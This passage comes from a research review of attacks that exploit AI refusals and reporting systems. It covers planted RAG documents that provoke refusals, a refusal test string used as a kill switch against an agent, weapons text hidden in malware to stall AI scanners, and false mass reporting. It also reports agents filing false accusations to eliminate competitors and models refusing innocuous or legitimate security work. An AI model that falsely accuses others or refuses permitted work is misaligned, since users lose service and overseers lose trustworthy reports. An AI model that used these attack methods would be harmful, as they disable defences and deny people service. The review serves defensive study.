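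However, GPT-5.2 was a more familiar target than this suggests, because it had also written the documents, with advice in the prompt to consult its own safety mechanisms for ideas. When the open model Qwen3-32B wrote the documents and Llama 3 was again the substitute, the attack succeeded on GPT-5.2 62.0% of the time. With Qwen as the writer and DeepSeek-V3.2, the usual substitute, the three headline rates fell to 60.2%, 56.2% and 69.2%. The attack therefore works even when the target doesn't write the blocking documents, though it seems to work better when the target does.

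Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse similar things for similar reasons. If so, a text that looks risky to one model should look risky to others. They checked whether the same documents tended to block many models at once, using this ratio:

R = variance in the number of models that each document blocks ÷ sum of p(1 − p) over the models

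Here p is the share of documents that block a given model. If the models responded independently, R would be about 1. For example, if each of nine models had a 65% chance of being blocked, about 97% of documents would block between three and eight of them. The observed ratio averaged 3.2, so documents that blocked all the models or almost none were much more common than they would be by chance.

The pattern also held across developers. Li and colleagues took pairs of questions, one on which a model had been blocked and one on which it hadn't, and tried to tell them apart by how many models from other families had been blocked on each. This worked about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wording alone didn't explain the result, since a classifier that used only the words and two-word phrases in the question and document did no better than chance within a single model and collection.

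This is good evidence that models are vulnerable to the same documents, but weaker evidence that they share refusal criteria. Some invented risks may be more believable than others, and some questions may have weaker genuine documents competing with the planted one. Either would make several models refuse the same questions. But in five open models, TabooRAG's documents consistently moved activations along the refusal direction, which supports the explanation based on refusal. The older attacks had less effect on the more capable models.

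### Defences against blocking documents

Li and colleagues tried six defences against TabooRAG with GPT-5.2 as the target. The table gives the percentage of questions that the attack still blocked.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 68.5 | 94.5 |
| Reword the question before searching | 74.1 | 43.8 | 95.4 |
| Remove fetched documents that look like prompt injection | 76.9 | 71.2 | 83.1 |
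| Remove fetched documents that seem irrelevant | 71.3 | 66.7 | 78.5 |
| Check whether the documents justify a refusal | 75.9 | 66.0 | 93.8 |
| Reject implausible documents on upload | 75.0 | 64.7 | 92.3 |
| Reject likely fake news on upload | 53.7 | 67.3 | 76.9 |

Most of the defences barely helped, and none worked well on all three collections. Rewording the question made a large difference only on MS MARCO. The fake-news classifier did best on Natural Questions but had almost no effect on MS MARCO, perhaps because the documents written for MS MARCO's varied web searches read less like news. Some defences slightly increased the attack's success. Li and colleagues suggest that the filters sometimes removed genuine documents and left the blocking document behind.

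Checking refusals with a second model failed because that model reads the same planted document, which supplies a reason to refuse, and so rates the refusal as well supported. Measuring perplexity, which exposed jamming and MutedRAG, also failed because TabooRAG's documents read like ordinary prose.

When Li and colleagues had the writer leave out specific invented events, files and dates, the share of documents that passed the plausibility check fell from 96.3% to 14.8%, and the attack's success rate fell from 75.0% to 11.1%. But among the documents that passed, about three quarters succeeded with or without these details. The details seem to have mattered mainly for getting past the check, although the few vague documents that passed may have been unusually good ones.

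Fetching more documents also backfired, although it had weakened jamming. TabooRAG generally succeeded more often as the system fetched more documents, up to ten, the most Li and colleagues tested, because the blocking document was more likely to be among them. Suo and colleagues saw the same with MutedRAG.

All six defences judge a document by its text or its relation to the question. None checks whether the reported danger exists, for example by looking for the supposed advisory at its source. The experiments tested each defence only on its own, so a combination might do better.

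### Knowing the question in advance

An attacker who writes one document per question needs to know what people will ask. Shafran and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the exact wording, which is realistic when a company runs the same questionnaire on every supplier or an application offers a fixed list of questions, but less so for an open search box. TabooRAG's results on reworded questions show that it tolerates some variation, but each of its documents still covers only one question. Such attacks are therefore much better suited to hiding a single fact than to disabling a whole assistant.

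The attacker also has to get the document into the collection. None of the four papers tested its attack on a live service. Liang and colleagues used news articles they had gathered, and the others used standard public collections, which hold millions of real documents. Li and colleagues deliberately avoided planting documents in public indexes or working services. A live service might rank sources by reputation, remove suspicious pages or take days to index a new page.

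*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the one demonstration on a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from an organisation's files. The researchers set up a workspace for a fictional clothing company and added a false sales report, marked confidential, with a statement that it overrode other documents. When a user asked about jacket sales, Copilot replied that its security policy prevented it from answering. It also withheld the genuine report, which the user was allowed to read. The researchers gave no success rate, and Microsoft may have changed the product since 2024. But the attacker needed only the access of an ordinary employee who could share a file with colleagues.

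## Have attackers used AI refusals outside the laboratory?

Attackers have planted text meant to provoke AI refusals in a web page, in software packages and in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The malware cases show that attackers are trying this, but none includes evidence that a working scanner missed something as a result. In the clearest success, which was more modest than evading a scanner, someone repeatedly shut down an AI agent by posting a string of characters on its Wikipedia talk page. Anthropic had published the string to help developers test their software.

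### A test string that became an off switch

Claude streams its answers to other software a few words at a time, while a guardrail checks the exchange. If the guardrail detects a violation of Anthropic's policies, it ends the answer and returns a code that means "refusal". No message for the user comes with the code, so developers have to write software that notices it and responds sensibly. To test that software, they would normally have to send Claude a forbidden request. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* offered a special string to send instead, which reliably triggered the same refusal.

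The string could trigger the guardrail from anything Claude read, including text the user hadn't written. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an outsider could leave the string, such as support tickets, wiki pages, log files and group chats. An agent that opened one of these would read the string and stop. As with eBay's lockout, the detector worked as designed but reacted to something that didn't indicate harm.

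The refusal also persisted. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so chat software resends the whole conversation with each new message. Once the string was in that history, the guardrail blocked every later request, however harmless the new message was. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused part of the conversation before continuing. Software that saved its history and skipped this step would keep getting refusals until someone fixed the history.

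clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, describes a failure of this kind. The author is the affected agent, which runs on Claude and works to a schedule. Someone posted the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". From then on, each session ended when the agent fetched the page. It produced no error message, so the failure looked like a timeout or a bug.

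The first clue was a series of policy violations in the logs, which suggested the agent was doing something wrong. Its operator stopped it from working on Wikipedia, but this didn't help, probably because the saved history still contained the string. It took twelve hours to find the cause. The operator then changed the software to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the history. The details come only from the agent's own account, but the failure matches what Anthropic predicted in its instructions.

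Stopping an inspection could do more damage than stopping an assistant. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated audit in which a model reads a document and decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the model stops before any check begins, and the record can look as if the audit finished normally. Frichette adds that a customer of a shared service could put the string in their own conversations to keep a compliance bot from reviewing them. Both scenarios are hypothetical. Frichette lists one piece of malware as having used the technique but does not describe any scanner that it stopped.

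### Keeping AI systems away

Some people used the string to keep Claude off their own sites. The blogger Aphyr, who was getting a lot of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a personal site. When Aphyr then asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat interface showed a message that its safety filters had flagged and paused the conversation.

This was an unreliable barrier. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only where the page formatted it as computer code, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one. The string had no effect on other companies' models. It also affected ordinary readers as well as spammers, since the conversation would pause for anyone who asked Claude to summarise a post.

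In 2025, Lee and Park proposed a more general version that doesn't depend on one company's test string. They suggested hiding text in web pages to trigger the safety training of malicious agents, such as those sent to collect personal data, and make them give up. But harmless agents may read the same pages, so the text has to stop only the malicious ones.

### What Anthropic changed

According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer stopped Claude. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, a later version of the instructions, doesn't mention the string. The current version, *Handle streaming refusals*, says that each refusal now comes with a category and a short explanation, which would have saved clawtom's operator time. It recommends retrying on a different Claude model, because the same one will usually refuse again. It also warns that a refusal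 arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it.

These changes removed a trigger that anyone could look up and that worked almost every time. Refusals still persist until developers clear the refused message from the history. Ordinary text about weapons can still set off a guardrail, although less predictably, and malware authors have started to use it.

### Weapons text in the Hades packages

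Programmers build much of their software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download from public registries. The main ones are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker who gets malware into a popular package can reach everyone who installs it. A family of worms called Shai-Hulud has spread through these registries since September 2025, stealing passwords and access keys. Some versions use what they steal to publish more infected packages.

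In June 2026 a wave of malware called Hades reached PyPI. SC Media reported that Socket, a company that sells package scanners, first found 37 infected files across 19 packages and then 23 more infected package versions. Several of the packages were genuine tools for biology research. The malware was in a heavily scrambled JavaScript file.

Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a long comment at the top of that file. Comments are notes in code that the computer skips when it runs the program. This one contained fake system instructions and, according to SC Media, a request for help producing biological and nuclear weapons. Since the comment had no effect on the program, it was almost certainly written for a language model checking the file.

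Security firms described the purpose of the text differently. Socket thought it was meant to derail the analysis by making the model refuse or by confusing it. StepSecurity described a prompt that told the model to report the package as clean. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* gave the same account as StepSecurity and listed refusal as another way for a scanner to fail. It also listed two variants of the malicious file, so the firms may have examined different texts.

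None of these reports shows that the comment got malware past a scanner in real use. OSV's *MAL-2026-5314* (2026), an entry in a public database of software security problems, states that the weapons text makes AI scanners skip the file, but describes no test. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* mentions one person who asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the file and was told the chat had been paused. The article calls this attempt unscientific.

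The evidence that scanners coped is also limited, and it comes from companies that sell them. Endor Labs reports in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* that it quarantined six packages within 30 minutes of their publication on 8 June. The attackers had uploaded them with an unusual tool, a warning sign that comments inside a file could not hide. However, the OSV entry for what appears to be one of the six is dated 6 June, so the timing is uncertain. Socket published its AI scanner's correct description of one Hades package, but that package contained only a small program that searched for the malicious file elsewhere, so the scanner did not have to process the weapons text.

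A successful attack might go unnoticed, because nobody has an obvious reason to investigate a package that installs normally. The published reports also come from companies that caught the malware. The lack of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

### GuardBreaker

In September 2026 the security software company ESET reported the same trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia. Early in the attack, the group used a short Windows script that included, as a comment, a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. The rest of the script downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a program that brings in more malware and that ESET has seen only this group use. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

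ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. This fits the group's other recent attacks, in which its malware checked whether common analysis tools were running. But ESET doesn't report that the target used an AI scanner or that any scanner refused to read the script. Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so its presence is also weak evidence that the group had seen it work.

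Attackers have other ways to stop a scanner from reaching a verdict. ESET mentions a JavaScript package whose main file repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can read at once. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested seven models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts after adding comments that falsely described the code as safe. When a script had at least 1,000 of these comments, some of the most capable models returned refusals or garbled text instead of a verdict. The comments weren't dangerous, so the volume of text probably caused the failures.

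Making a file longer was even more effective. In tests by Cloudflare, which sells security services, models detected nearly all malicious scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those larger than 3 megabytes. This suggests that attackers may not need weapons text at all.

### JFrog's test

Cohen's June 2026 article for JFrog provides the most direct evidence that such text can stop an analysis. JFrog took a file from an npm package infected by another version of Shai-Hulud. The file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons, followed by scrambled malware. JFrog gave the file to several models in the ways people ordinarily use them, including through chatbots, direct software requests to an API, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

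Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every way JFrog tried. Gemini's guardrail blocked it over the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen finished the analysis and pointed out both the planted text and the malware.

Cohen also watched the blocked answers being generated and saw that they already mentioned the suspicious code and the planted text before the guardrail deleted them. This is good evidence that a separate filter stopped the analysis and that the underlying model could have completed it.

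But JFrog tested only one file, and Cohen doesn't give the number of runs or the model versions. Cohen also doesn't report testing the file without the weapons text, so the malware alone might have set off Claude's guardrail.

### Weapons text that had no effect

In an April 2026 case study, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) looked for ways to make a website's code harder for AI to analyse. He hid different kinds of material in a harmless program that simulates the physics of a network diagram, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the program.

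Text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had no effect. The model dismissed it, along with false comments and legal threats, as unused code or an attempted prompt injection. Each design was tested only once.

Guzmán Lorenzo found that code could cause refusals when it behaved like malware. The added functions collected login details, wrote ransom notes and listed security flaws to exploit. A suspicious name alone wasn't enough. When a function had a name suggesting stolen passwords but only calculated a distance, the model classified it as physics code. The table shows results from repeated tests over the API.

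| File | Request | Model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, with malware-like functions | Ordinary | Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 |
| Readable, with malware-like functions | Ordinary | Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 |
| Scrambled, no malware | Ordinary | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 5 |
| Scrambled, no malware | Framed as a practical task | Opus 4.6 | 1 of 5 |
| Scrambled, no malware | Framed as a security task | Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 |

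Describing the work as a security task was enough to make Opus 4.6 refuse a file with no malware in it. Campbell and colleagues similarly found that models often refuse people doing legitimate security work.

The samples are too small to give reliable rates. A model that refused 37% of the time would still refuse three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The scoring also adds some doubt, because a program counted any response containing terms such as "malware" or "do not run" as a refusal, and a helpful report on a malicious file could easily contain both. Guzmán Lorenzo checked ten responses by hand, and the program had classified all ten correctly.

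### Guardrail, model or setup?

Claude never delivered an analysis in JFrog's test, but in the April study it read weapons text and carried on. Cohen saw a separate guardrail delete the analyses in JFrog's test, which explains how they ended. But the guardrail doesn't fully explain the difference, because Opus 4.6 had one too. According to Anthropic's instructions, the streaming filters apply to every model from Claude 4 onwards. Their sensitivity may vary between models. In an earlier version of the instructions, Anthropic advised developers who saw frequent refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 to try Haiku 4.5, which had different restrictions.

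JFrog may also have used a newer model with a stricter filter. Anthropic's Fable 5 had an overactive filter when it came out in June 2026. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that the filter was triggered at the start of nearly every session, including one where he had typed only "hello". If JFrog tested Fable 5, the block may have had little to do with the weapons text. The same may be true of the paused chat that Tom's Hardware mentioned, because that person was using Fable.

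Another important difference is that Guzmán Lorenzo put weapons text in a harmless program, while JFrog's file contained real malware. The April results suggest that the malware could have been the stronger trigger. They also show that a model's response can depend on how people use it. Opus 4.6 refused a file with malware-like functions and misleading names in all five runs over the API, but spent eight minutes analysing a file of the same design in a single run in Claude Code.

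The best-supported explanation is therefore that the guardrail ended Claude's analyses in June, but what triggered it is still uncertain. Testing JFrog's file with and without the weapons text, several times on each of several named models, would largely settle the question.

### Refusals as protection for code

A company may want to stop others from using AI to analyse its software, for instance to keep a competitor from learning how it works. *Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to prevent this by provoking refusals. The system can alter a program in eight ways without changing what the program does. Four are meant to trigger refusals by adding comments that warn of danger, giving variables or functions names that suggest weapons or malware, or inserting insecure code that never runs. The others try to confuse the model or cut its answer short.

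Acoda searches for a good combination like this:

1. It makes several versions of the program, each altered in one way.
2. It asks three small open models to restore each version to plain code. A refusal gets the highest score, and any other response scores higher the more mistakes it contains.
3. It keeps the versions with the highest average scores and adds another alteration to each.
4. It repeats the scoring and selection until the best version has three alterations.

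Rao and colleagues tried this on 100 short Python programs. For comparison, they also altered the programs with randomly chosen methods. The table shows the percentage of programs that each of the three models refused to analyse.

| Model | Random alterations | Acoda |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 26 | 70 |
| CodeLlama | 21 | 84 |
| CodeGemma | 0 | 0 |

The paper's headline attack success rates are higher because they include failed analyses as well as refusals. DeepSeek-Coder's 95% rate, for example, combines 70% refusals and 25% failures. Acoda's refusal figures may also be somewhat high, because the model that sorted the responses classified some that expressed difficulty as refusals.

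The altered programs also affected models that Acoda hadn't used in its search. GPT-4o refused more than 40% of the programs. Larger models often detected the alterations, and in one example DeepSeek-R1 recognised the inserted insecure code and removed it. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

The programs ran as fast as before but were about twice as long. Every final version contained warning comments, some of which told the model outright to stop, so part of the effect was ordinary prompt injection. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning the code before analysis could weaken the protection. Malware authors could use the same method because it doesn't depend on the program being legitimate.

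### Who is to blame?

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, blamed the Hades trick on models that refuse too aggressively. Socket and JFrog put more of the blame on the systems built around the models. Socket criticised scanners that paste a suspicious file into a model's input without marking it as untrusted. Cohen mainly criticised systems that treat a refusal as a sign that the scanner found nothing.

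Both companies sell scanners, so they benefit if customers decide they need a better-designed one. Their argument about missed malware is still sound, because whoever builds the system around the AI can keep it from approving code that the AI refuses to analyze.

Marking the file as untrusted is a less complete answer. It may help a model distinguish the text from a request for a weapon, but a separate guardrail can still react to the words. Cohen notes that the guardrail evaluates the whole input and would have fired wherever the weapons text appeared in the file. Cohen also concedes part of Scott-Railton's point, warning that a more cautious model gives attackers "a more reliable off switch".

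Better handling of refusals also leaves the refused analysis undone, so a person or another tool still has to do it. In clawtom's case, the refusals themselves caused all the harm, since nobody mistook one for a pass. The fix therefore had to come from Anthropic or from software that removed the string before Claude read it.

Making guardrails less sensitive can make models easier to misuse. If a guardrail ignored code comments, someone could ask for help with a weapon in a comment and then request an "analysis" of the file. A filter that checked the model's answer could often tell the two cases apart, because a report on malware doesn't need to contain information about building weapons. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all produced such a report in JFrog's test. But JFrog didn't check whether those models were also easier to misuse, so we can't tell from the test whether Claude's stricter guardrail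 made it any safer.

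## Can false accusations get accounts, content and software locked?

False complaints have led Instagram to disable users' accounts and Google to remove competitors' pages from its search results. Software registries and AI agents also act on accusations, although most of the evidence about agents comes from experiments. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account or machine, because these services accept reports from outsiders.

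### From accusation to appeal

A false accusation typically goes like this:

1. The accuser fills in a form, which takes minutes and usually costs nothing.
2. Software or a busy moderator decides whether the complaint looks valid.
3. The service removes the content or suspends the account, often before hearing from the accused.
4. The accused notices, works out what the complaint was about and appeals.
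5. Someone reviews the appeal and may restore what the service took down.

The attacker gains from the delay between removal and restoration, and US copyright law sets a minimum for that delay. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a site that hosts other people's material is protected from liability only if it removes reported material "expeditiously". If the user formally objects, the site has to wait at least 10 business days before restoring it. A shop that earns $500 a day from a removed page would lose at least $7,000 in those two weeks, even if it objected at once and the accuser never replied.

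Services have good reasons to act before hearing from the accused. A scam page or a stolen intimate photo can do most of its harm within hours, so requiring a hearing before any removal would also help real offenders.

### Bans for sale

In 2021 Motherboard reported that people were selling Instagram bans as a service. Prices started at $5, according to PetaPixel's *Scammers Accept Cash to Get Anyone Banned from Instagram* (2021), and the sellers abused Instagram's protections against impersonation and self-harm. They also had links to at least one service that restored banned accounts, which could cost thousands of dollars. A seller who offers both services can charge one customer for a ban and, if appeals are slow, charge the victim to reverse it.

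Some people who sell account bans choose targets that are already close to breaking a rule. ProPublica investigated one seller, known as OBN, who claimed to have made about $300,000 from banning and unbanning accounts. Sellers like him often target people whose posts verge on nudity, which Instagram prohibits. A moderator is probably more likely to believe a complaint that is nearly true.

The best evidence that false reports work comes from Meta, which owns Instagram and had little reason to exaggerate how easily its system could be fooled. 404 Media's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage* describes Meta's lawsuit against Idriss Qibaa, who said on a podcast that more than 200 people paid him monthly to keep their accounts. He claimed to make over $600,000 a month. Those figures are boasts, but Meta's complaint alleges that he got accounts banned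 simply by submitting fake reports. Instagram disabled the accounts on the same day, and restored some of them that day too.

Reports may also have effects that the victim can't see. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* cites users who said that Instagram showed their posts to fewer people after others reported them. The evidence is thin, consisting of users' claims, one informal experiment and a marketing professional's secondhand statement. If this does happen, the victim gets no notice and has no decision to appeal.

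### Campaigns against activists and journalists

Political groups use the same method. In *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, Gleicher (2021) announced that Meta had removed a network in Vietnam that tried to get critics of the government thrown off Facebook. Its members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against a target, most of them alleging impersonation. Some members made their own accounts into copies of an activist's profile, then reported the real profile as fake. Earlier that year, Facebook had removed a separate group called E47, which, according to Pearson of Reuters, mobilised its members to report posts they disliked.

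Repeating a false complaint helps the attacker even if moderators are careful. If a moderator considers each complaint separately and wrongly accepts one in 1,000, an attacker who sends 1,000 complaints has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A service can avoid this by treating repeated complaints about the same thing as one complaint.

Meta's announcement doesn't give the number of activists who lost their accounts, so it is better evidence of the attempt than of its success. Later reports contain little information about how common such campaigns are. Meta's *Security* page gives a total of more than 200 hostile networks removed since 2017, but this combines mass reporting with espionage, harassment and covert influence campaigns. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers five kinds of threat, none of them mass reporting. Meta may have found fewer such networks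 or chosen to write about other things.

People who want to suppress journalism have used copyright complaints much as the Vietnamese network used impersonation. They copy a news article to a website they control, backdate the copy, and then report the original as stolen. In 2022 Lumen, a Harvard-based archive of takedown requests, identified more than 30,000 notices that appeared to use this trick.

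### Fraudulent copyright notices

The largest alleged campaign to reach court was commercial. In November 2023 Google (2023) sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, alleging that they used 65 Gmail accounts to send fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses while claiming to represent large companies and celebrities. One notice about a T-shirt design was sent in Amazon's name, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Sues Group Over Fraudulent Copyright Takedown Requests* (2023). Google believed the men had ties to websites that sold printed T-shirts and wanted to remove rival shops from Google's search results.

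Estimates of the damage vary. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sues Over Fraudulent & Weaponized DMCA Takedown Requests* (2023) repeats a figure of up to 620,000 web addresses. The complaint mentions thousands of further notices, which may explain the difference. Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* says the fraud removed the websites of over 100,000 businesses and cost them millions of dollars. Google seems to have confused pages with businesses, because the complaint counts web addresses, and a single T-shirt shop can have thousands of them.

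No court examined the evidence in detail. The two men never responded to the lawsuit, and Google asked for no money, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. In September 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Google a default judgment, which a court can give when the other side doesn't defend itself (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, 2024).

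Google has handled more than 9 billion removal requests, most of them legitimate, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*. The 117,000 addresses come to about one for every 77,000 requests. A company that tracks only its overall error rate could easily miss a campaign of this size, even one that ruins the shops involved.

### Reversals on appeal

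The number of successful appeals does not measure how many accusations were false. YouTube's automatic copyright system, Content ID, made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won about 60% of the disputes, or 2.2 million.

It is possible that few of those 2.2 million claims were malicious. Content ID can match the wrong recording, a rights holder can misunderstand who owns a song, and an uploader wins a dispute by default if the claimant doesn't reply in time. On other services, an appeal may succeed because a moderator misread an honest report or because the rules changed before the appeal.

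Malicious claims can also succeed without ever being reversed. Many people don't appeal because they don't know how, fear giving their name and address to the accuser, or no longer need the content by the time a decision would arrive. To detect malice, a service has to look at the accusers, such as by checking whether one group of accounts keeps making claims that fail.

### Harmless images that match banned ones

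Services also block images automatically by comparing them with a list of banned ones. The comparison uses perceptual hashing, which turns an image into a short fingerprint that changes little or not at all when someone resizes or compresses the image.

One simple method shrinks a picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares. It writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others. Compression hardly affects which squares are brighter than average, so the 64 digits survive it. But a square close to the average can switch from 0 to 1 after a change too small to notice. An attacker can therefore adjust a harmless picture until its digits match those of a banned one. If H is the method that produces the fingerprint, x the harmless image and y the banned one, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that

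H(x + δ) = H(y)

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer showed in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) that, for almost any pair of images, an attacker who knows the fingerprinting method can alter one to match the other's fingerprint. Both worked at Facebook, which uses image fingerprints.

The problem became widely known in August 2021, when Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. Apple's method, NeuralHash, uses a neural network to give each image a 96-bit fingerprint. Within about two weeks, programmers had extracted the network from Apple's software and published two different images with the same fingerprint. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) then reported that about 90% of the images tested could be changed to match the fingerprints of other images, mostly with barely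 noticeable changes. It warned that attackers could use such images to get political opponents persecuted. In 2023, Prokos and colleagues produced similar matches for two widely used systems, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ.

Apple replied that a false match alone would not get anyone reported. An account would need about 30 matches before Apple could see any of the images. Apple's servers would then check those images with a second, secret fingerprinting method, and a person would look at them before Apple reported anyone.

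These protections would have made it hard to frame someone with altered pictures of harmless subjects such as dogs. An attacker could have made the images harder for Apple's reviewers to rule out by altering legal pornography instead, because the reviewers would have seen only low-resolution copies. But the attacker would still have had to get dozens of images into the victim's photo library and past the secret second method. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, so nobody tested these protections in real use.

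The attacker also needs the fingerprint of a banned image, and services keep their lists secret. An attacker could instead get a harmless image's fingerprint added to the list. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) notes that the same method can give a harmful image the fingerprint of a harmless one. Someone could alter a harmful image so that its fingerprint matches that of a campaign poster, for example, and then report it. If the service correctly banned the image and added its fingerprint to the list, it would start to block the poster. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had warned of this kind of poisoning, which, like the allergy attack on Autograph, causes the defence to generate a rule that blocks harmless material.

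### Bans and police referrals by AI companies

Outsiders can't see someone's private conversations with a chatbot, so they can't easily report them. They would have to get alarming material into the account, perhaps by sending the victim a file or picture to ask the chatbot about. Shi and colleagues' altered photos, which the image version of Llama Guard labelled as sex-related crimes, would suit this purpose. But their experiment only covered how the filter labelled the photos, and a ban would depend on what the company did next.

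A false accusation could also lead to a report to the authorities. US law requires online services to report apparent images of child sexual abuse to a national clearing house, which passes the reports to the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team of human reviewers examines conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others. The reviewers can ban the account, and may refer the case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. As with Apple's plan, human review is the main protection against a false report, but a reviewer who sees only the flagged messages may not realise that the alarming part came from someone else's file.

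An account can stay closed even after police clear its owner, as happened in one case that involved no attacker. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photos, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, which held his email, contacts and family photos.

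### Quarantined software

Worms such as Shai-Hulud put package registries under even more pressure to act quickly. In 2024, PyPI introduced a quarantine that lets administrators block installation of a reported project while they investigate, and lift the block if the report is wrong. By the end of that year they had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one.

That is a good record, but it comes from having a person look at each report first. PyPI's administrators have also considered automatically quarantining projects that receive enough credible reports. This would stop malware sooner, especially at night and on weekends, but anyone who could imitate or mislead several trusted reporters could use it to block a legitimate project.

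The harm could spread to other software that depends on that project. In 2016 left-pad's developer withdrew the 11-line JavaScript package from the npm registry after a dispute over another package's name. Thousands of programs that depended on it, directly or through other packages, could not be built until npm restored it.

### AI agents that accuse one another

Systems in which AI agents report one another have the same weakness. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that competed to market products, run chatbots or catch fish from a shared lake. Each group had rules, and any agent could report another for breaking them. At first, a single report was enough to remove the accused agent.

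Half of the agents were built to misbehave. In one version, the researchers trained them on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting. These agents still filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot simulations, and some reasoned explicitly about eliminating competitors. The system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as misbehaving ones. In the fishing simulation, the same agents reported mostly real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that accurate reporting was also in the agents' interest, because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

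The researchers then tried other ways of handling reports. The table shows how well each method removed rule-breakers rather than rule-followers when the misbehaving agents were the specially trained ones. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every accused agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
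| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove accusers who are wrong | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weight reports by the accuser's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing every mistaken accuser did worse than chance in the chatbot simulation, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes too. It worked very well when the researchers had explicitly told the bad agents to abuse the reporting system. The method with rising penalties was more dependable, coming first or second in 11 of 12 settings. It gives each agent a reliability score:

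reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that checks have confirmed, f is the number they have rejected, and k controls how strongly rejected reports lower the score. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. With k at 3, an agent with five confirmed reports and no rejected ones scores 0.88, while one with five of each scores 0.13. The system checks an accused agent only when its accusers' scores add up to at least 2/3, so six accusers with the second record would be needed to trigger a check.

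Records help less when many of the accusers are dishonest. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built a shared system in which agents rate the tools, websites and other agents they use. One false rating of zero lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. In simulations, agents that gave all others the lowest rating did almost no damage until they approached half the population, when the system came to classify nearly every honest agent as bad.

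When agents sent work only to well-rated peers, the system also almost stopped detecting liars, because they no longer gathered new evidence about the low-rated agents they avoided. A wrongly accused agent would presumably have trouble clearing its name for the same reason.

Some agents judge accusations quite well without a formal system. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), two colluding agents praised each other and spread false criticism of the other agents. With most of the models tested, the other agents still did better than the attackers, and the more capable agents compared reports and discounted the false criticism.

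*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes tests on agents with email and chat accounts. A researcher emailed two of them, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both refused to cut the owner off. However, they confirmed their decision by asking the supposedly stolen account whether it was genuine, and a thief would also have said yes. They also rejected every other proof of identity, so an owner who really had lost an account could not have persuaded them. In another test, someone posing as an agent's owner persuaded it to spread a false accusation.

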